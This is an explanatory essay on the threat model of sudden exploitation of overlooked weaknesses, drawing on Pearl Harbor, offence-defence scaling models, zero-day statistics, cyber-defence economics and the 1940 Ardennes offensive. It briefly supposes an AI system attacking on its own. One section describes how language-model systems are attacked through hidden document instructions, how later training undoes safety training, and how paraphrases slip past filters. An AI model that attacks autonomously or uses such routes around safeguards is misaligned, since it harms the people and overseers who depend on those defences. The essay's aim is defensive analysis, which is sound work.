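# Sudden exploitation of overlooked weaknesses by capable adversaries and AI systems: the threat models and their historical cases

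## What the threat model claims, and the terms it uses

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want and which routes are open to them. In the sudden-exploitation model, an attacker finds a weakness that nobody guards, puts its whole effort there and wins a lasting advantage before the defender can respond. The attacker may be an army, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own.

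The threat model has no agreed name. Historians and strategists write about surprise attack, as Roberta Wohlstetter did in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of why American intelligence failed to foresee the Japanese raid. Computer security specialists describe much of the same threat when they discuss zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) uses the term "strategic surprise", and some writers on AI risk describe a "blitz" by a machine that strikes before anyone can react. These terms are not interchangeable. A surprise attack can fail and a zero-day can do trivial damage, so neither term includes the claim that the attack decides the conflict.

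### Ordinary threat modelling and its limit

Engineers model threats before they build. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners organise the work around four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the answer is good enough. For a bank's payment server, the asset is the ledger, and the adversaries include thieves and resentful staff. Their capabilities run from a stolen password to custom-built software, and their routes include the public website, the maintenance login and the supplier who ships updates. Some methods start from one of these elements. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the American standards agency NIST, starts from selected data and models attack and defence around it.

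Threat modelling produces a list of threats. A University of Wisconsin textbook chapter, *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), recommends sorting that list by risk, defined as the likelihood of a threat multiplied by the harm it would do. Its example is a traveller who lives 150 miles from the airport and allows five hours for the trip. That is long enough to allow for a traffic jam or a flat tyre, but not for every mishap on the same day. The traveller accepts the remaining risk because guarding against everything would not be worth the extra time.

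A few terms describe what goes on the list:

- The attack surface is all the points at which a system can be attacked.
- A channel is any route by which information or influence can enter or leave a system, whether or not the designer intended it. A network cable is a channel, and so is the faint hum of a power supply if someone can read data from it.
- A flaw is a mistake in design or code that lets an outsider make the system do something its owner does not want.
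- An exploit is a working method that turns a flaw into access or damage. Many flaws never get one.
- A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Publishing a patch protects nobody until the owner of each machine installs it, and the delay is the patch gap. The gap opens when the fix comes out, or earlier if enough information to find the flaw is already public.

The method's weakness is that it lists only the routes the analyst can think of. Dwivedi (2024), in *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering*, attributes this to analysts' reliance on databases of known flaws and past incidents, since past incidents represent only some of the threats. Intelligence forecasts help little with a system that must last for decades, because they depend on partial knowledge of what adversaries are developing.

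Dwivedi's remedy is to generate scenarios from categories. He describes an attack along six dimensions, such as the mode of access and the stage in the system's life. Five of the dimensions have three possible values and the sixth has five, which gives 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 combinations, few enough to review and prune. This method reaches combinations that no one has yet seen, but it still depends on the categories. Dwivedi names three primary modes of access (an outside connection, the supply chain, physical contact) but adds that an advanced adversary can get in by other means, for example by modulating a power, acoustic or laser signal. An analyst who considered only the three modes could miss those.

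Ranking by risk creates a second blind spot. If the analyst wrongly judges a route infeasible and sets its likelihood close to zero, the product of likelihood and harm is also close to zero, however severe the harm. The route then drops to the bottom of the list, so a threat that the analyst did think of can still be overlooked.

### A chain of four claims

The sudden-exploitation model starts from these blind spots and adds claims about the attacker and about time. Written out, it asserts that:

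1. An overlooked weakness exists. The defender does not know of it, or knows of it and wrongly judges it unusable.
2. The attacker finds it first, and finds a way to use it, before the defender closes it.
3. The attacker can concentrate there. It has the means, and the opening is wide enough to take them.
4. The gain becomes decisive within the defender's adaptation time. Adaptation time is how long the defender needs to notice the attack, understand it and close the route; a decisive gain is an advantage that the defender cannot later reverse.

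All four conditions must hold. If the defender covers so much of the attack surface that few gaps remain, which may be called defensive saturation, the attacker has to fight at a guarded point and the attack is not sudden. If a gap exists but the defender's own testers find it first, they close it and the attacker's preparations are wasted. An attacker who finds the gap first may still be unable to concentrate there, since a mountain track may carry a patrol but no tanks, or an exploit may work on only one rare model of machine.

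A failure of the claim about decisive gain is the hardest to notice, because the attack itself can still succeed. A defender with defence in depth, meaning further barriers and reserves behind the first line, can lose the first line and recover. So can a defender who restores yesterday's data from a backup. The gain is decisive only if the attacker can turn the breach into something irreversible in less than the defender's adaptation time. If the defender is quicker, the attacker has made only a limited gain, as in a raid.

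The threat model requires all four claims to be true, so small doubts about each add up to a larger doubt about the whole. An analyst who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). A vivid account of an undiscovered flaw supports only the claim that such a flaw exists. Formal models of the search for unguarded points bear mainly on who finds the gap and how much the attacker commits to it.

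Generous and colleagues' case about AI and American defence is a current example of the chain. They hold that AI systems can explore routes no human has considered. Where checking a candidate takes little effort, a state can make an enormous number of attempts, and it needs only one success. Defenders are slow to respond, since even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, so the existence claim remains a conjecture for the systems they discuss. They doubt that anyone can modify present systems well enough to protect them from weaknesses that AI might find, and think it safer to keep ready a wide variety of weapons that no single discovery could defeat together. They are trying to break the chain at its last link, on the assumption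 that the earlier links may hold.

### Three kinds of oversight

"Nobody guards it" can describe three different situations, and each calls for its own remedy.

A weakness may be unknown to every defender, as most zero-days are until attackers first use them. The remedy is to search for such weaknesses, but defenders cannot be sure they have found them all.

Defenders may know about a weakness but dismiss it because they concluded that no attacker could use it. Searching for weaknesses does not help in this case, since this one is already on record. They have to reconsider that judgement, and preferably test it, whenever the attacker's tools might have changed.

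Or the defender may know of the weakness and accept that it is dangerous, but not yet have fixed it. Every machine in a patch gap is in this position. Such a weakness is not strictly overlooked, but it is still undefended when an attacker finds it, and the defender needs to fix it faster.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a looser list in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) excerpts. His list includes contingencies that occur to no one, procrastination, and novelty introduced by the enemy. It also includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, so an organisation can overlook a danger that each of its members knows about.

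### Torpedoes in shallow water: Pearl Harbor, 1941

In their attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, the Japanese used a route that the defender knew about but had dismissed. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft dives steeply before it levels out at its set depth, and it sticks in the mud if the water is shallower than the dive. Japanese torpedoes plunged about 150 feet in the open sea, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015).

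The US Navy had considered the danger to its ships at Pearl Harbor. On 11 November 1940 British carrier aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships anchored in Taranto harbour. Eleven days later Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to the fleet's commander that since Taranto his concern for the ships at Pearl Harbor, "already great, has become even greater". The congressional report *Pearl Harbor Attack* prints the letter.

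In a letter of 15 February 1941, now *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1941), Stark gave 75 feet as the minimum depth of water for a successful torpedo drop and 150 feet as the desirable depth. He concluded that the shallow water at Pearl Harbor "limits the need for anti-torpedo nets". The attack on Taranto seemed to support his figures, because Stark understood that the British had dropped their torpedoes in 14 to 15 fathoms (84 to 90 feet). In March Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, reported a depth of 45 feet at Pearl Harbor and advised against nets. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's new commander, agreed that the harbor should go without them until someone developed a light and efficient net.

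Four months after Stark's letter, his own office withdrew the rule. Admiral Royal Ingersoll's circular of 13 June, the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), went to the naval districts, with Kimmel on the list for copies. It reported that American and British torpedoes had recently run well after dives of considerably less than 75 feet. Ingersoll wrote that no depth of water guaranteed safety, but he called an attack in ten fathoms (60 feet) or more "much more likely", and a reader in Hawaii, where the water was 45 feet deep, could find that reassuring.

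Taranto proved that aircraft could torpedo battleships inside a defended harbour, but not that they could do so at Pearl Harbor, where the water was shallower. Ingersoll's revised figures put most of the British drops in 13 to 15 fathoms of water, with several perhaps in 11 or 12, and the museum gives a range of 60 to 75 feet. Even the shallowest of these figures is 15 feet deeper than the depth Bloch reported for Pearl Harbor. Correll's (2017) article on the raid treats the two harbours as about equally deep, which the Navy's letters contradict. His view that it is an exaggeration to call Taranto the blueprint for Pearl Harbor is better supported, because Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was already considering a strike there and Taranto confirmed that the idea was feasible.

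Japanese engineers modified aerial torpedoes to work in Pearl Harbor's shallow water. The navy had met the depth problem in 1939, when torpedoes ran into the bottom during a harbour exercise. By the summer of 1941 pilots were dropping them from ten metres at very low speed, but the torpedoes still dived to about 20 metres, twice what Pearl Harbor allowed. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum attributes the problem to roll. A torpedo's horizontal tail rudders can lift its nose as soon as it enters the water, but only if it lands upright. If it lands on its side, the rudders steer it off course, and if it lands upside down, they drive it deeper. The engineers used small side fins, controlled by a gyroscope, to keep the torpedo from rolling as it fell. Wooden covers gave the fins thirty times their normal area in the air and snapped off when the torpedo hit the water.

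With level entry, the crews could set the rudders to pull the torpedoes up at once. Torpedoes dropped in September dived to about 12 metres, and by early November most stayed within ten. In a last trial with three crews, two torpedoes ran and one stuck in the mud. A Japanese officer quoted in Military History (2001) remembered complete success after the change, but he was speaking after the war, and the failed drop makes his memory doubtful. The carrier *Akagi* brought the final batch to the fleet on 24 November, two days before the fleet sailed.

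Nobody in Washington had heard of the gyroscopic fins, but the Navy already knew that torpedoes were a possible route of attack, and it could have closed that route without knowing about the fins. Nets around the battleships would have obstructed a torpedo however it managed its dive. Military History recounts that two of the strike's leaders agreed to torpedo any nets they found and, if that failed, to crash their aircraft into them. They found none, and the harbour's depth was only one reason for that. The nets of the day were also heavy, expensive and slow to lay, and they took up room that a crowded harbour needed. Still, these drawbacks looked prohibitive partly because the danger looked remote. The case fits what Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter, called "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

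According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Row During the Attack*, 29 torpedo planes attacked the line of battleships beside Ford Island and scored up to 21 hits. *Oklahoma* and *West Virginia* sank within minutes, and bombs destroyed *Arizona*. All seven battleships in the line were out of action by the end of the raid, so the claims about existence, discovery and concentration all held.

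The claim of decisive gain held only for a time. Japan's battle line had clear superiority for months afterwards, but two of the seven ships were fit again within weeks and three more after repairs of a year or longer, while *Oklahoma* and *Arizona* never returned to service. The American aircraft carriers, which one of the torpedo pilots remembered as the first-priority targets, were not in port. The shallow water had failed to keep torpedoes out, but it did help afterwards because, according to a U.S. Navy history, ships that sank in harbour were not lost in deep water with most of their crews.

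## How analysts model the search for unguarded weaknesses

The Navy misjudged one route into Pearl Harbor, but most defenders have many routes to watch, too little money to guard them all well, and no warning of which one the attacker will choose. Researchers have built small mathematical models of this problem. The models treat attack and defence as investments and calculate how often the attacker gets through as those investments change.

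### What happens when both sides invest more

A contest success function is a formula for how much success an attacker can expect, given what the attacker and the defender each invest. Economists use such functions to study competition, and *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) applies them to invasions and cyberattacks. The formula is E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, and E[S] is the attacker's expected degree of success. Investment can be measured in dollars, troops or hours of work.

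With such a formula they can define the offence-defence balance, meaning the relative ease of attacking and defending. Sean Lynn-Jones had defined it in 1995 as the ratio of spending that an attacker needs for victory. If $3 million of offence just overcomes $1 million of defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that on this definition $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million, as if the total never mattered. They propose two measures that can change with the size of the defender's investment:

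- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen degree of success. A higher number means an easier attack.
- Success-from-a-ratio is the success that the attacker can expect when the defender invests a fixed multiple of the attacker's sum.

The defender's total spending matters because a partial defense can achieve little. If a country walls off half its border, an invader can go through the other half. Doubling the spending closes the whole border, which is far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the historical example of the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border before the German invasion of 1940.

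Their invasion model replaces the wall with troops. A front has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender cannot tell which, so it spreads its total force D evenly, with d = D/N at each point. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the maximum useful concentration, M, beyond which soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way. Troops behind cover have an advantage, so the attacker must outnumber them by some ratio B to break through. If the attacker sends a force a against a point, the force that gets through is a − B × d, or zero if that number is negative. E[S] is the total that gets through across all points. The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point as identical.

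Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points, a required ratio of 2:1 and a maximum concentration of one unit per point. Their formula then gives these values:

| Defending force | Force that gets through if the attacker has equal numbers | Attacking force needed to get one unit through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | no force is enough |

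With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. When both sides have two units, the attacker can overwhelm two points and get more force through. In the last row, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker can fit at most one unit at any point, so its advantage there can't exceed 2:1, however many troops it has in reserve.

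Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive, to describe a pattern in which growth on both sides helps first the attacker and then the defender. They call the first phase gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation. Military analysts had the idea earlier. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops per mile to leave no weak points, and in 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the attacker's advantage with a model of several dozen parameters.

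The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate this mechanism. Allied deception forced the German army to guard many plausible beaches, which left weaker defences where the Allies landed. The Allies still struggled to get ashore, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that they had concentrated nearly as many troops as they could usefully land. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every beach they considered plausible. With much smaller forces, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything inland.

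Their model of zero-days has the same structure. A system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them until none remain. The attacker and defender search independently, and a flaw the attacker finds counts as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is E[S] = A × (N − D)/N. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaw at low effort, then falls as more of the attacker's finds are flaws the defender has also found.

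Both models are cases of a general one, in which the attack surface consists of separate routes and each side covers each route to some degree. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, though the pattern can also arise without them:

- Local defence superiority: an attacker achieves almost nothing on a route that the defender covers fully.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every route fully.
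- Gap exploitation: at some lower level, the attacker probably covers at least one route so much better than the defender that it achieves something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and each surviving missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. As both sides add more, the average number of hits rises without limit unless the defender can fill the sky with so many interceptors that every missile must collide with one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could do this, because the interceptors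 would get in one another's way. Saturation is more plausible, but far from certain, for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

This result qualifies the sudden-exploitation model. A more capable attacker eventually loses its advantage if the defender's resources also grow and the defender can cover every route. But the defender covers only the routes on its list, so a larger budget spread over ten known points gives no protection at an eleventh that the planners have dismissed.

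The models also cover only a single round, so they cannot represent a defender who brings up reserves, a limitation Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. They measure success by how many troops get past the line or how many zero-days the attacker holds. Neither count measures whether the attacker can turn the breach into a decisive gain.

### One part-time attacker against ten million hours of testing

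Eighteen years earlier, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had reached a gloomier conclusion from a similar starting point in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined an IRA member who wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. The Army's computers run a large product such as Windows 2000, which Anderson assumes has 1 million flaws, each surfacing on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The Army's security officer has the source code, dozens of PhDs and an agreement to share findings with allied states, which together allow 10 million hours of testing a year.

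If a system has a million flaws and each surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing, testers find one flaw per thousand hours. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours in his first year therefore finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours finds about 10,000 flaws, but the chance that they include the attacker's is only about 1 per cent (10,000,000 divided by 1,000,000,000).

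Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and a 10 per cent chance, but his own inputs give 10,000 and 1 per cent. He wrote that the defender would find the attacker's flaw after ten years, by which time the attacker would have found nine more. The corrected figures strengthen his argument because they raise the average wait to a hundred years. He concluded that even a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex, and that nobody can prevent this while there are enough flaws for different testers to find different ones.

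That conclusion holds for the budgets he chose. The next table, which is not his, extends his example by multiplying both budgets by the same factor, so the defender always has 10,000 times the attacker's hours. If flaws surface at random, a defender who tests for t hours misses a given flaw with probability e^(−t/10⁹).

| Both budgets multiplied by | Flaws the attacker finds in a year | Chance that the defender has missed a given one | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
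|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | about 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

The attacker's position improves over the first hundredfold increase in testing and then collapses. This is OD-scaling again, and it appears even though the defender does vastly more testing than the attacker, by the same ratio throughout. Anderson described the stage where the attacker gains. The later stage is hard to reach, since the table's bottom row requires ten billion hours of testing a year, or more than a million machines running day and night.

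The collapse also depends on every flaw being equally easy to find, which is unlikely. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an argument by Anderson and two co-authors that returns from testing a large system soon diminish, once testers have found the obvious flaws. Suppose that half the flaws are a hundred times harder to find, surfacing once in 100 billion hours. At a thousand times the original budgets, the attacker would then have about 4.5 usable flaws instead of the table's 0.05, nearly all of them from the harder half.

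Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the flaws affect security. The attacker could make up for this with a hundred helpers, or a grey market for trading discoveries, and still need far less effort than the defender. Second, one repair might remove many flaws at once, as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) might remove a whole class of memory errors. Third, engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Anderson thought this unlikely for commercial reasons, because it would make applications harder to write, and software companies compete for the people who write them.

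Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Anderson joked that Microsoft would start ignoring the security officer's messages long before he had reported every flaw he found. Some people whom the models count as defenders would also rather keep a flaw secret than report it. Anderson's example is the head of an American intelligence agency who learns of a new way into Windows 2000. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would give the agency access to the computers of 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model treats everyone with an interest in repair as a single defender, so it overstates the defence wherever some of them keep flaws secret.

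### How often two parties find the same flaw

Both calculations assume that attacker and defender search independently. The best-known evidence on this point comes from a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), which followed a private group's collection of zero-days. In a talk on the study, Ablon defined the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that someone else independently discovers and discloses in a given period. The rate was 5.7 per cent within one year and less than 1 per cent within the first ninety days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Over the lifetime of the collection, 40 per cent of the flaws became public. Herr and Ablon stressed in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the choice of period makes a large difference.

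Exploits in the collection had a life expectancy of 6.9 years but, according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter survived for less than eighteen months and another quarter for a decade or longer. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs had shorter lives than the rest. The dataset was small and may not have been typical. A practitioner at Exodus, a company that supplied a zero-day to a law-enforcement customer, told Motherboard that in his experience the average life was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

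RAND's figure suggests that real-world testing was far short of the peak on Anderson's curve. In his example, the attacker's stock of flaws is largest when the defender has a 63 per cent chance of finding any given flaw within the year. If flaws surface at random, RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent corresponds to about one-seventeenth of the testing needed to reach that peak, so more searching on both sides would have favoured the attacker. This is a rough inference from one collection. The figure also counts only flaws that somebody made public, so it misses cases where a rival agency found the same flaw and kept it secret.

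The low rate is consistent with independent search but does not prove it. Searchers would produce the same rate if they worked independently and found 5.7 per cent of all flaws in a year, or if they found only 1 per cent but tended to look in the same places. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many flaws exist in total, which nobody knows for a large program.

AI tools could change both how much attackers and defenders search and how far their discoveries overlap. If the tools multiplied both budgets in Anderson's example by ten, the attacker would find ten flaws a year, and the defender would have missed nine of them if the two sides searched independently. But if similar tools led both sides to similar flaws, the defender might already have found most of the ten. An overlap of 90 per cent would leave the attacker with one usable flaw, the same number as before the budgets grew.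 Garfinkel and Dafoe raised this possibility in 2019 and found that more correlated discoveries would favour the defender. For that reason, they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

Overlap between the weaknesses that attackers and defenders find helps only a defender who runs the tool first and repairs what it finds. Attackers also have a reason to avoid this overlap, by choosing unusual tools or searching code that the defender has neglected. Even two copies of the same tool may find different weaknesses if their users give them different instructions.

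### Waiting to see which route the attacker takes

In the models so far, a defender who cannot tell where the attack will come either spreads its effort evenly or searches at random. A defender can also wait to see which route the attacker uses and then close it. Böhme and Moore (2010) built a model, the iterated weakest link, to find out when waiting is rational.

The defender has an asset and faces n possible threats, each with its own countermeasure at a known price. It knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker, so it may rank the threats in the wrong order. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker takes the cheapest route still open if the attack would be profitable. If the defender can invest again in later rounds, it learns from each attack where the weakest link was.

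Fraud on British bank cards followed this pattern. When the banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops and losses from cards lost or stolen inside the country fell. The banks had predicted this, but not how quickly criminals would switch to other methods. Thieves went on cloning British cards and withdrew money from foreign cash machines that did not check the chip. Fraud by telephone and internet, where nobody presents a card, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to issue devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

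Böhme and Moore's numerical example has 25 threats and an asset worth $1 million. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one costs $1,000 more than the one before. They call a defender "static" if it must make all its investments at the start, and "dynamic" if it can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Static: threats blocked | Static: rounds with an attack | Dynamic: threats blocked at the start | Dynamic: rounds with an attack |
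|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven cheapest attacks, those costing the attacker up to $25,000. Under moderate uncertainty, a static defender blocks one more as a precaution. Under high uncertainty, it blocks none, because any countermeasures it could afford would probably leave open a cheap route that the attacker would find, and the money would be wasted. A dynamic defender can start with fewer countermeasures and learn from the attacks. Under moderate uncertainty, it suffers more attacks than the static defender but earns a higher return on its security spending, 52.8 per cent compared with 31.2 per cent, because it avoids paying to block routes that no attacker would have used.

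Böhme and Moore add, however, that a moderately uncertain defender does better to buy more countermeasures in advance when they require a large outlay that cannot be recovered. Where no such outlay is needed, they argue, some breaches that newspapers report as negligence may be side effects of a sensible strategy.

The conclusion depends on the size of the loss. In the example, an attack costs 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, so the defender can survive several attacks and learn from them. If an attack gives the attacker a decisive gain, the defender has no later round in which to apply the lesson. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a bank that faces card fraud but reckless for a fleet in harbour, even if both are equally unsure where the attack will come.

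Waiting can also harm other people. Böhme and Moore leave this harm out of their calculation and suggest it may need a public response. Hastings and Sethumadhavan simulated how large it might be in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (2025). Their model has 5,000 companies, 200 insurers and 50 ransomware gangs, which break into computers and demand payment to restore the data. Each gang targets 100 companies per round. A company that spends 1 per cent of its resources on security, roughly the real-world average, stops 28 per cent of attacks, and its protection decays unless it keeps paying. In each round, every company chooses to buy security, buy insurance or do nothing, depending on which minimises its expected loss for that round.

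When Hastings and Sethumadhavan left security spending up to the companies, most did nothing in most rounds, and the companies ended with no money in all 100 runs. A compulsory minimum of 1 per cent did not prevent this. The gangs survived on small, weak targets for some 700 rounds, while the stronger companies ruined themselves by spending on security. With a minimum of 2 per cent, the companies' average protection passed 70 per cent within about ten rounds, before the gangs could afford to attack well-defended targets. The attacks stopped, and the companies spent less on security in total than under the 1 per cent minimum. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

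The gangs' use of weak companies as a stepping stone to strong ones emerged from the rules without being programmed. One company's rational decision to wait can therefore finance the attack on its neighbour. The figure of 2 per cent deserves much less confidence, because Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that the model is realistic, and in most of their runs no company ever earns new money. When they let the companies' wealth grow by 1 per cent or more per round, it outpaced the ransoms even though spending on security fell to nothing. The companies also look only one round ahead, so the simulation shows that short-sighted optimisers fail but does not test patient ones.

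### Whether testing can ever finish, and what makes an attacker give up

Defensive saturation requires a finite attack surface. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines what happens when the attack surface keeps growing. The paper considers systems built on large language models, where an attack can be a particular wording, a long conversation or an instruction hidden in a document that the system reads. Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible.

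Analysts begin with a fixed list of N possible attacks. They assume that each round of testing has at least some minimum chance ε of revealing each open attack, that the defender repairs whatever it finds by the next round, and that no later update undoes a repair. Under these assumptions, the defender eventually closes every attack, and the chance that any remain open after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t. For a million attacks and a 1 per cent chance of discovering each one per round, the defender can be 99 per cent sure of having closed them all after about 1,850 rounds.

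If the list of attacks keeps growing, the result is weaker. The defender still closes each attack eventually, but at every moment some other attack may be open. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with an endless list of attacks, of which the defender has closed numbers 1 to t by round t. Attack 500 is closed from round 500 onwards, but later attacks are still open in every round. A persistent attacker needs only the attacks that are open at the time, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's far side of the curve may not exist for such a system.

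A repair that closes a whole family of attacks, as Anderson's new compiler would have done, improves the defender's prospects. Suppose that 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families and that each round of testing hits one attack at random. A defender who closes one attack at a time needs about 7,500 rounds on average to close them all, by Majumdar and Chavan's formula, while one who closes a whole family at each discovery needs about 29.

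All three assumptions are hard to meet in practice. For example, further training can undo a language model's earlier safety training, and a filter that blocks one malicious prompt may let a paraphrase through. Majumdar and Chavan recommend rerunning every past attack after each update, along with a set of harmless requests, so that a filter that blocks everything would fail the test.

A defender who can never find every flaw may still make attack unprofitable. The second half of the paper is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The defender chooses how fast it finds flaws, m, and how fast it repairs a breach, μ. The attacker then decides how much effort, a, to spend looking for a flaw, at a cost of c per unit. Each unit of effort adds r to the attacker's rate of discovery, so the attacker finds the flaw first with probability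 ra/(ra + m). An attacker who does so earns v per unit of time until the defender repairs the breach, which takes 1/μ on average.

The first unit of effort therefore brings in about vr/(mμ) and costs c. The attacker does best not to search at all if the cost is at least as high as the return, which means m × μ ≥ vr/c. The defender can meet this condition by finding flaws faster, repairing breaches faster, or both. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting in. Doubling both rates raises their product to 4, so the attacker no longer gains by searching.

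Tools that make the attacker's search more productive raise the threshold in proportion. If AI made each unit of the attacker's effort ten times as productive, the defender would need to increase the product of m and μ tenfold, for example by making both discovery and repair a little over three times as fast.

Buying that much protection may not be worth it. When discovery and repair are both expensive, the cheapest course in the model is to buy nothing extra and accept the losses. At intermediate prices, the defender buys some protection and the attacks continue. In that middle range, cheaper repair does not always reduce the number of breaches. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the attacker gets in 58 per cent of the time whether or not the defender can invest in faster repair, but the investment reduces the average time the system spends compromised from 0.58 units to 0.25. The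 numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to data on real attacks.

Their attacker gains steadily over time, like a spy who reads a ministry's mail until someone notices, whereas the attacker in the sudden-exploitation model hopes to take the whole prize at once. If the attacker collects a lump sum V at the moment of entry, the same reasoning gives the condition m ≥ Vr/c, which no longer depends on the speed of repair. The defender can then deter the attacker only by finding the flaw first or by making the prize smaller or slower to collect.

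## The Ardennes in 1940 and again in 1944

Two German offensives in the Second World War show how much a defender's reserves can matter, a factor that Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model leaves out. Both surprised the defender by coming through the Ardennes, a region of wooded ridges and narrow valleys in southern Belgium, Luxembourg and the neighbouring part of France. The first, in May 1940, led to the fall of France within six weeks. The second, in December 1944, stopped short of its first major objective, the river Meuse.

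### Why France left Sedan weakly defended

France had built the Maginot Line, a belt of fortresses along its border with Germany, and kept its best troops for Belgium, where it expected the main attack. Sedan, a French town on the Meuse at the western edge of the Ardennes, lay between the fortresses and those troops. An army coming from Germany had to cross about 70 miles of difficult country to reach it.

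The French general Charles Lanrezac reputedly called the Ardennes a "death-trap" in 1914, according to *Victory in the Ardennes*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. But Germany sent three armies, almost a million men, through the forest that year, so French planners knew that an army could cross it. They expected the crossing to be slow because the attacker would have to bring up heavy guns and ammunition before it could fight its way across the river, and they counted on using that time to reinforce Sedan.

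Accounts of the campaign commonly say the French expected the Germans to take about nine days to reach the Meuse through the Ardennes. In a 1938 map exercise, the French general André-Gaston Prételat calculated that German motorised troops could get there in sixty hours, but General Maurice Gamelin, who commanded the French army in 1940, thought the exercise too pessimistic. The Germans attacked on 10 May 1940, reached the river on the evening of 12 May and crossed it on 13 May. In *Ardennes-Alsace*, the US Army historian Roger Cirillo also says the tanks took three days to cross the southern Ardennes, on dry roads and against weak opposition.

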